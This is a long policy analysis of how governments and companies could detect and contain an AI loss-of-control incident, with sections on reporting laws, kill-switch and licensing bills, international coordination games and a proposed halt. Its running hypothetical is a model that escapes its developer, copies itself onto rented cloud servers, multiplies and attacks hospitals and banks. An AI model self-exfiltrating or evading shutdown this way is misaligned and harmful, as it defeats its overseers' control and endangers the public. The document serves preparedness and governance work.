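The developer will probably be the first to notice a loss of control incident, if anyone does. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. The cloud provider may see only a paying customer running large programs. Victims see an attack but may not know that an AI system is behind it.

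The right response to an AI crisis depends on who or what caused it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A government that guessed wrong might threaten another country over a model that had escaped from a company at home.

Someone then has to lead the response. If hospitals and banks were attacked from rented computers, that job could fall to the cybersecurity agency, the police, the health and finance ministries or an AI regulator. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so each agency could reasonably wait for another to act. In the United States, two government officials were still "sketching the problem space" in a presentation in May (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*,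 2026).

The agency in charge may next have to order a cloud provider that has done nothing wrong to switch off a customer's machines. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after a hack by an OpenAI model. Congressman Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that it would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. But a developer's switch works only on machines the developer controls, and the escaped copy is running on somebody else's. The agency would therefore have to send its order to the cloud provider, and it would need another government's help if the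 machines were abroad.

Restoring services can conflict with containment. The team hunting for copies will want to keep suspect computers switched off and preserve the evidence on them, while a hospital will want its computers back at once. If nobody has the authority to settle such disputes, the team may lose hours arguing with each victim.

A delay of even a few hours could matter a great deal. If the model doubled its number of copies every six hours, one copy would become 16 after a day and about 4,000 after three days. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and argues that the second kind calls for immediate investment in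 resilience, so that an AI system has less to attack. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines options for countering a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, including a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the global internet. Either could do enormous damage, so it is much better to act while a phone call to one cloud provider is still enough to contain the AI.

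### Reports need a capable recipient

Legislators have so far focused on making companies disclose information. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and both include duties to report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues object that these duties rely on a recipient who can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage, and that the laws do not specify this response.

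If companies reported half of all escapes in time and the government could stop 10% of those, it would stop 5% of all escapes. A strict law that raised timely reporting to 95% would increase this only to 9.5%. If the government instead became able to stop 60% of the escapes reported in time, it would stop 30% of all escapes with no change in reporting. With both improvements, it would stop 57%. Likewise, a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a government that can do nothing about it.

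Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues state that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 may have little effect until then, even if it formally applies. The escaped model in the example would more likely fall under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, whose Code of Practice has its own reporting requirements.

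Employees could report risks that their company does not disclose. SB 53 protects them from retaliation for disclosing a catastrophic risk, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing such risks. If a model escaped and an engineer in another department noticed strange traffic leaving the company's network, the engineer would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report violations of the law, and the escape might not have broken any law.

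A government can also learn to handle incident reports by receiving them. Officials who have read them for two years will recognise a serious one faster than officials reading their first. Starting with reporting therefore makes sense, as long as the government uses the time to build the other capabilities it needs. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI policy, calls for both mandatory incident reports, with powers to investigate them, and well-defined response capabilities to be in place before the next major incident.

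### Capability lists that leave out AI

Britain and the United States already have ways to check what their governments can do in an emergency. In 2026 the UK's National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a "red team" looked for weaknesses in the assessment. Because the British risk register treats AI as a chronic problem that builds up over time, Mengesha and colleagues consider this assessment the only current way for the UK to prepare for a sudden AI emergency. But no body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would require across departments.

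The American equivalent, the Target Capabilities List, dates from 2007. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it still reflects planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, although the threats have changed. A similar list for AI would go out of date much faster.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas for monitoring and prevention, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing does not show that Chinese officials could stop an escaped model, but it may make it easier for them to ask for the staff and powers to do so.

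More detailed plans exist on paper. RAND published an outline for a loss-of-control response plan in October 2025, and Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues criticise both for covering one class of threat in depth and ignoring the others. That criticism is a little unfair to Wasil and colleagues, who consider three scenarios, including loss of control.

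Two of the missing preparations cost very little. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and check whether officials have working contacts with AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. They cite Chatham House's finding that such networks formed during, rather than before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. In the example of the escaped model, an official who already knew whom to call at the cloud provider could act hours sooner, before one copy of the model becomes several.

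### A registry of planned responses

Companies are no better prepared to act together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what everyone should do when prevention fails. Cloud providers and ministries may learn from a policy when a company will withhold a model, but not what the company would do in the first hours after a model escapes. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous it is. Companies, regulators and cloud providers would then be discussing the problem for the first time while it was happening.

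Other dangerous fields have arrangements for reporting and classifying incidents. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a set time. Nuclear regulators classify accidents on a common international scale, so they do not have to agree during an accident on what counts as serious.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger their response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans. It might find that an AI company expected its cloud provider to shut down the machines while the provider planned to wait for a court order, or that three companies were relying on the same team of consultants.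 Drills and real incidents would then help improve the scenarios.

The registry would also reduce uncertainty about what others will do. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much would be enough, even though they wanted it to succeed. Filing a plan, like making an if-then commitment, does not require agreement on the odds of a catastrophe.

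Companies have little reason to prepare on their own, because they pay the full cost of standby capacity while most of the benefit goes to others. Precise plans also make it harder for them to bargain with regulators or change course under competitive pressure. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing. Companies could also post a bond, which they would forfeit if the conditions that trigger their plan were met and they failed to act.

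A bond works poorly for rare events, however. Suppose that keeping an emergency team ready costs a company $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which only $5 million would fall on the company. The public should want the team, but the company loses $5 million a year by having it. If there is a 5% chance each year of an incident in which an unprepared company would forfeit its bond, the bond has to be at least:

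$5 million/0.05 = $100 million

If the chance is 0.5%, the bond has to be $1 billion. Regulators could avoid requiring such a large bond by making companies forfeit money when they fail a drill. With one reliable drill a year, a $5 million penalty would be enough.

Mengesha acknowledges other weaknesses. The scenarios may be too narrow, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Organisations may file detailed plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and officials may then feel safer than they are. Companies may try to keep expensive scenarios off the list, while agencies may try to add scenarios that expand their own role. A full set of plans would also show an attacker, or a capable AI system, where the defence was weakest. Mengesha would therefore restrict access to the plans, although this would make it harder for outsiders to notice bad ones.

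The registry has no track record, and the case for it rests mainly on analogy. The capability-planning pilot also found that coordination helps in most AI crises, but it adds less support than it might seem to, because Mengesha conceived that study and wrote its first draft. Still, a trial would be cheap, requiring only a few scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. A country could begin alone, and even a single exercise with one developer and one cloud provider might reveal that neither knows which official to call.

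### Building the ability to act before deciding how to act

A government may want to prepare without committing itself to strict regulation. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from LawAI, argue that governments should avoid regulating AI heavily for now but build up their capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They base this on four premises:

1. AI may bring about a change at least as great as the industrial revolution within ten years.
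2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm or good they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

The first premise requires only a real possibility, so a sceptic can accept it without expecting the possibility to happen. The second premise is the reason to delay detailed rules. Winter and Bullock cite a Californian bill from 2024 that would have covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model underlying a leading model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature could pass a new law.

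Libertarians are most likely to dispute the third premise. Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and that an unprepared government will probably regulate in a panic. Their reply seems persuasive if AI becomes as powerful as the first premise allows. The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure channels within weeks could wait to do so. The British AI Security Institute receives about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both the US and the EU struggle to recruit.

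Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend are modest. They include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security at AI companies, and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. By their account, one abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

The amount they would spend is radical because it is almost unlimited. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping is worth its cost, given the stakes. But this reasoning would justify nearly every measure in a portfolio, so it does not help a government choose between them. Even with unlimited money, the same few specialists cannot test models, plan shutdowns and inspect companies' security all at once.

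Supporters of an international halt object that AI development continues while a government only prepares. Winter and Bullock answer that a halt has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that its supporters should want a more capable government in any case. The second point is a good one, since a government could not enforce a halt without knowing who was training which systems. But keeping options open does not settle when to use them. A company may always be able to argue that the evidence is not yet clear enough to act on, which is a reason to agree on signposts for action while building the capacity.

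Winter and Bullock chose not to recommend broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them, though they acknowledge that the classic catastrophes call for quick and decisive executive action. Their measures would help officials learn that a model had escaped and understand what it could do, but the officials might still lack the power to order the cloud provider to shut it down.

### A power in use

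Events in the United States soon showed why Winter and Bullock were cautious. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order states that it creates no compulsory licence. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one because it invoked no statute that would allow it.

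Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the publicly available one, but in practice everyone lost access. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that this should not become "the long-term default".

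It is hard to tell whether this was a sensible precaution or an abuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary, and the newsletter also reported the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over safeguards on military uses of Claude. Published criteria would have helped outsiders judge, but the administration reportedly completed its framework for such cases in August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

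Secret criteria also give a government leverage over companies. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might at first serve the public but later restrict free speech. Large companies could capture the process too. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing would protect established developers from new competitors, who would be less able to withstand the delay.

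These are good reasons to limit a government's power to block AI models, but June 2026 is weak evidence against having one at all. The administration had no licensing law and used export controls instead. Without such a law, officials may have to rely on older, vaguer powers that work poorly in an emergency and have few safeguards against misuse. Even Anthropic, which lost access to its own market, argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

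A better law could let officials order a shutdown at once but make the order lapse after two days unless a court confirms it. Those two days are when officials most need speed in the case of the escaped model, while a government that wants to punish a company usually needs longer. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order to a judge by 14 June, instead of keeping the models off the market for 19 days. This would not stop a government that ignored its courts, and even a two-day shutdown could do serious harm just before an election.

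Legal limits also depend on who applies them. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the optionality argument, concedes that new authorities could be abused. A reader replied that the US Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often regulated technology, and that it would now be hard to build an expert staff there. A government may therefore need to divide the work among several bodies. For instance, one agency could test models, another could order a shutdown and a court could review the order, although each extra step could also fail in an emergency.

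The withdrawal is also weak evidence of whether the US government could handle an escaped model, because Anthropic still controlled both of its models and could simply obey. A government that can intimidate a company may still be unable to find a rogue copy of a model on a rented server.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to give the government explicit authority over the most advanced models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

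| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |
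| Distinctive feature | Least prescriptive | Full licensing | Liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on the pace of development |

The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on to the revised version. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

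The MONITOR Act would in effect give the administration's current practice a legal basis. That should make decisions easier to predict and to challenge in court, but it would also make the government's leverage over companies permanent. Approval before release would come too late for the model in the example, which escaped while only its developer was using it.

The SAFE AI Act fits that case better. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law took effect. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Of the three proposals, this one would give the government the most power to prevent a loss of control, but that power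 could also be misused the most. The Commerce Secretary heads the department that forced Anthropic's withdrawal in June.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could therefore have the power to stop a model long before the government had the evaluators who should advise on when to use that power. Congress could shorten this gap by giving CAISI, which already tests models, the money to start hiring now.

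## What does international coordination add, and what if it fails?

None of the three American proposals would bind a company that trains its models in China, and even a country with good laws can be harmed by what happens elsewhere. Infected people can carry an engineered virus across borders, and an escaped AI model can run on computers in whichever country checks its cloud customers least. A country that bans an open-weight model can't easily stop its residents from downloading it from abroad.

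Competition can also put a cautious country at a disadvantage. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* says most states hesitate to regulate AI too aggressively because they fear driving innovation elsewhere.

### The cost of being careful alone

Suppose two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race. AI brings each country 10 units of benefit. A country that races against a careful rival gains a lead, which takes 6 units from the rival. But each country that races also creates a risk of catastrophe, which reduces each country's benefit by 4 units on average.

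| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| A races | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B are in a prisoners' dilemma. Each gets 2 units more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 units each, although they could have had 10 each if neither had raced.

A simple promise to be careful would change nothing, because each country would gain by breaking it. Suppose instead that each promises to be careful only as long as inspectors find that the other is too. If the inspectors always catch a cheat before it gains a lead, the other country starts racing in time and both get 2:

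| | B makes the conditional promise | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the conditional promise | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Neither country can now lose by promising, and both gain if they both do. The inspectors do not even have to be perfect. If they catch a cheat with probability *q*, cheating brings 2*q* + 12(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 10 if *q* is above 20%. For a lead worth *L* and an average harm of *h* from each country that races, cheating does not pay if:

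*q* > (*L* − *h*)/(*L* + *h*)

If governments expect advanced AI to bring lasting dominance, they may value a lead at 36 units instead of 6, and inspectors would then have to catch 80% of cheats. But if both governments believe that racing does them more harm than a lead is worth, they will be careful without inspectors. Agreement therefore depends on both what governments believe about the danger and how well they can check each other.

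The example assumes that both countries are equally dangerous when they race. A government that considers its rival much more reckless may think that winning the race is the safest course.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Governments also have to decide how much restraint is enough. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment on this problem with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They played one of five versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version.

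Each student could give up to 20 chips to a common project. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group gave too few chips, each member lost €15. In one version, the group knew that it needed 150 chips. In the others, it knew only that the number needed lay within a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

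An expensive chip costs its giver €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide and the group has reached it, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, and a selfish player keeps it. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation will break down once the range is wider than:

15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

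| Chips needed | Average given by a group | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to make cooperation fail. With a range of 140 to 160, even the most generous group gave only 139. Between the first version and the last, the students' average proposal for the group rose from 152 chips to 166, while the average amount given fell by half.

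*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier study by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not make cooperation collapse. Mengesha applies the experiments to AI policy but writes that cooperation collapses if either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain. The earlier study supports only the claim about location.

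Cooperation on AI could be harder than in the laboratory. The students knew the range and that every number in it was equally likely, whereas AI experts disagree about whether there is a danger point. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes findings that people who share a resource of uncertain size tend to overestimate it and take too much. AI developers who do not know how far they can safely go may make the same mistake. And a student who kept a chip saved at most a euro, while a country that breaks an AI agreement may gain a lead over everyone else.

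However, the formula also implies that cooperation could survive more uncertainty if the loss were larger. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, it could survive a range of up to 158 chips, wider than any in the experiment. Governments that feared extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. Governments can also punish cheats, which the students could not do. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to help protect the ozone layer.

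Governments could also choose a limit themselves and agree on a penalty for anyone who crosses it. Every country would then know when the penalty applies, even if nobody knew the actual threshold for catastrophe.

### What governments have agreed so far

International coordination ranges from sharing information to accepting binding limits. It gets harder as countries have more to lose if others cheat. A country loses little by reporting an AI incident, even if its rival stays silent, but it could lose its lead if it stops training models while the rival continues in secret.

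| Form of coordination | What a country gives up | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Some secrecy about risks and incidents | A UN scientific panel exists; some governments and companies have promised to share alerts |
| Common testing standards | The freedom to judge safety only by its own tests | Government institutes work together on methods; no global standard is binding |
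| Joint crisis response | Some control over its own actions in an emergency | Mostly proposals |
| Binding limits with verification | The option to race, and some secrecy about how it develops AI | Proposals only |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government AI institutes that develop and compare tests. This work makes higher levels of coordination easier, because two governments cannot enforce a limit on capability if their tests give different results for the same model.

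The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 covers the first two levels and touches on the third. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and better sharing of alerts about serious incidents. They promise little more on crisis response than to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which would not include a copy that had escaped onto somebody else's computers.

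The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI.

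*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks effective means of enforcement. Its direct effect depends mainly on the companies that signed, since the two countries with most of the leading developers did not.

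The United Nations has wider membership but little enforcement power. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

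Many UN members have no leading AI company to restrict and are more worried about being left out. Participants in Barbados asked for shared regional pools of computing power as well as safety. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) suggests steps the UN could take immediately, such as using its scientific panel's evidence in its negotiations and paying for poorer countries to attend. Finlay calls these "no regret" actions, and they are easy to accept partly because they would not restrict any developer.

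In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Those thresholds would give states shared signposts for when to act together, but neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed the call.

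### Limits on capability

On 30 November, leaders of two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, called for limits on their own companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a memo in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases.

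The companies disagree about how to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Such training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within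 the limit while its models became more dangerous.

A limit that only American companies obeyed would also be hard to keep. Raschka estimated in December that the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models. If each new American model came out later by the full length of Amodei's pause, and Chinese developers kept their pace, the first pause would use up most of that lead and the second would eliminate it. In the United States, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and start-ups cannot.

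Inspectors could verify an international limit by checking how much computing a developer uses or what the developer uses it for. The amount is easier to check because the largest data centres need a great deal of power and depend on chips from a few manufacturers. But inspectors cannot tell from the amount alone whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced models in ways that independent auditors can check.

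Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A treaty might therefore have to start by monitoring power use and chip counts. This would miss some violations, but in the two-country example, inspectors needed to catch only one in five.

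### Will it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think a binding international agreement is nearly impossible under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and smaller countries want access to AI more than strict rules. A crisis could make the harm from inaction too great to ignore. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks.

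COVID-19 had a much weaker effect on international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues explain the difference by four conditions that the financial crisis met:

- It harmed the major powers alike.
- Institutions that could coordinate a response already existed.
- People broadly agreed about what had gone wrong.
- Somebody had the authority to act.

An AI crisis might easily fail to meet these conditions. People may disagree about who is to blame, as participants did in RAND's crisis exercise, and a cyberattack may hurt one power much more than another.

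Preparation could make agreement more likely. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties with fixed main obligations and other parts that governments can adapt to the crisis. For example, a US-led draft to phase down HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016. They also recommend agreeing in advance on which AI risks are unacceptable, giving AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, setting up hotlines between governments and building the technical tools to shut models down.

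These proposals are sensible even if the theory behind them is wrong. The study examines only three crises in detail, too few to show how often a crisis leads to agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues do not claim that crises are desirable. A government that simply waited for one would be gambling that the first serious AI disaster will be small enough to learn from.

### The case for a halt

Others think that only an internationally enforced halt can prevent human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that companies train an AI system until it behaves as they want, without designing its goals or being able to check what goals it has acquired. In their view, a system far more capable than people would achieve its goals even if they conflicted with human survival. They add that engineers normally improve a technology by learning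 from its failures, but the first failure to control such a system would kill everyone.

If they are right, a superintelligent system would make most other measures fail together. It would not matter which country built it, and one careful company could not prevent the disaster by stopping its own work.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They compare four futures:

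- Governments regulate AI as lightly as they do today.
- The United States races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide.
- Countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.
- Countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development, and later use it for a coordinated halt.

Barnett and Scher find the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but the last. Besides loss of control, they worry about misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would kill everyone could therefore still prefer a halt, for instance because an American bid for control might provoke a war with China.

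Yudkowsky and Soares would keep advanced chips in monitored facilities and might limit anyone outside those facilities to as few as eight of the best 2024 chips. They would also ban the publication of research on more efficient methods and, as a last resort, use military force against data centres that defied the treaty. They want enforcement this strict partly because training is getting cheaper. If the cost kept falling tenfold every two years, as it did after GPT-3, a model that costs $10 billion to train today would cost $100 million in four years, and a secret project would be much easier to hide.

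Critics such as Winter and Bullock reply that governments will not agree to a halt soon. American and Chinese leaders treat AI as a contest for national advantage. Supporters of a halt can answer that governments would see their interests differently if they believed the winner of the race would die too. In the two-country example, that belief alone is enough to stop the race.

Opinion within the industry has shifted somewhat. VandeHei and Allen describe reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A White House agreement that AI companies signed in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

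A halt could also do harm if it failed. If only careful countries obeyed it, careless ones would take the lead. If manufacturers kept making chips during the halt, developers could use all of them at once when it ended. That might cause the kind of sudden jump in capabilities that Dung and Mai expect would make several alignment techniques fail. A treaty could limit chip production too, but that would make it even harder to agree on.

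Enforcement also concentrates power, and an authority that could inspect every data centre and stop any project might abuse it. Supporters can reply that an inspectorate with the power to stop training would be much less dangerous than a company or government with its own superintelligent system. This reply is convincing for an agency that only inspects chips, but less so for one that also decides what scientists may publish. Enforcement could also start a war if it involved attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

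Even someone who accepts that the danger is extreme has to consider how likely a campaign for a halt is to succeed. Suppose the risk of extinction is 90% and the campaign has a 10% chance of removing it, which lowers the risk to 81%. Partial measures that cut the risk by a tenth would have the same effect, and if the two worked independently, pursuing both would lower it to about 73%. To justify working only on a halt, its supporters also have to show that partial measures achieve almost nothing or make a halt less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect partial measures to achieve almost nothing against superintelligence, and nobody can test that belief safely.

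### What is worth doing without an agreement?

Offline hospital records, faster software patches and a team that can detect an escaped model are useful whether or not other countries cooperate. Some national measures also make an international agreement easier to reach. A government that knows where its large data centres are and can test advanced models could prove that it was complying and check whether other countries were too.

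The value of a national pause or licensing rule depends on which country adopts it. Norway could license AI developers without affecting any of the leading ones, while an American rule would cover many of them. But the longer the United States acted alone, the more of its lead it would probably lose. It could announce that its restrictions will continue only if China adopts similar ones and allows inspectors to verify them.

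National projects to win the race, and threats to sabotage other countries' projects, work against an agreement because they give rivals reasons to hurry and to hide their work. Export controls on chips may slow a rival and so give careful developers more time, but they also encourage the rival to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count.

Resilience can also weaken an agreement, because it makes racing less dangerous. Suppose better defences halve the average harm from each country that races, from 4 units to 2. If both countries race, each now gets 6 units instead of 2. But a country that races undetected against a careful rival gets 14 instead of 12, so inspectors have to catch 50% of cheats instead of 20% to deter cheating. As long as an agreement remains unlikely, the extra protection seems well worth it. A government that still hopes for an agreement should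 invest in better verification as its defences improve.

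## How should effort be divided now and changed later?

A government cannot set the budget for each measure separately, because better defences can require better verification. Most published proposals are long lists of measures, with little guidance on how much to spend on each.

### What the published packages contain

One of the longest such lists is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database of more than 2,200 measures. Its researchers screened over 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. About half of the documents they used date from 2025. They excluded documents on a single sector or risk, which would rule out a plan to protect hospitals or screen DNA orders. The database therefore probably understates how much people have written about resilience.

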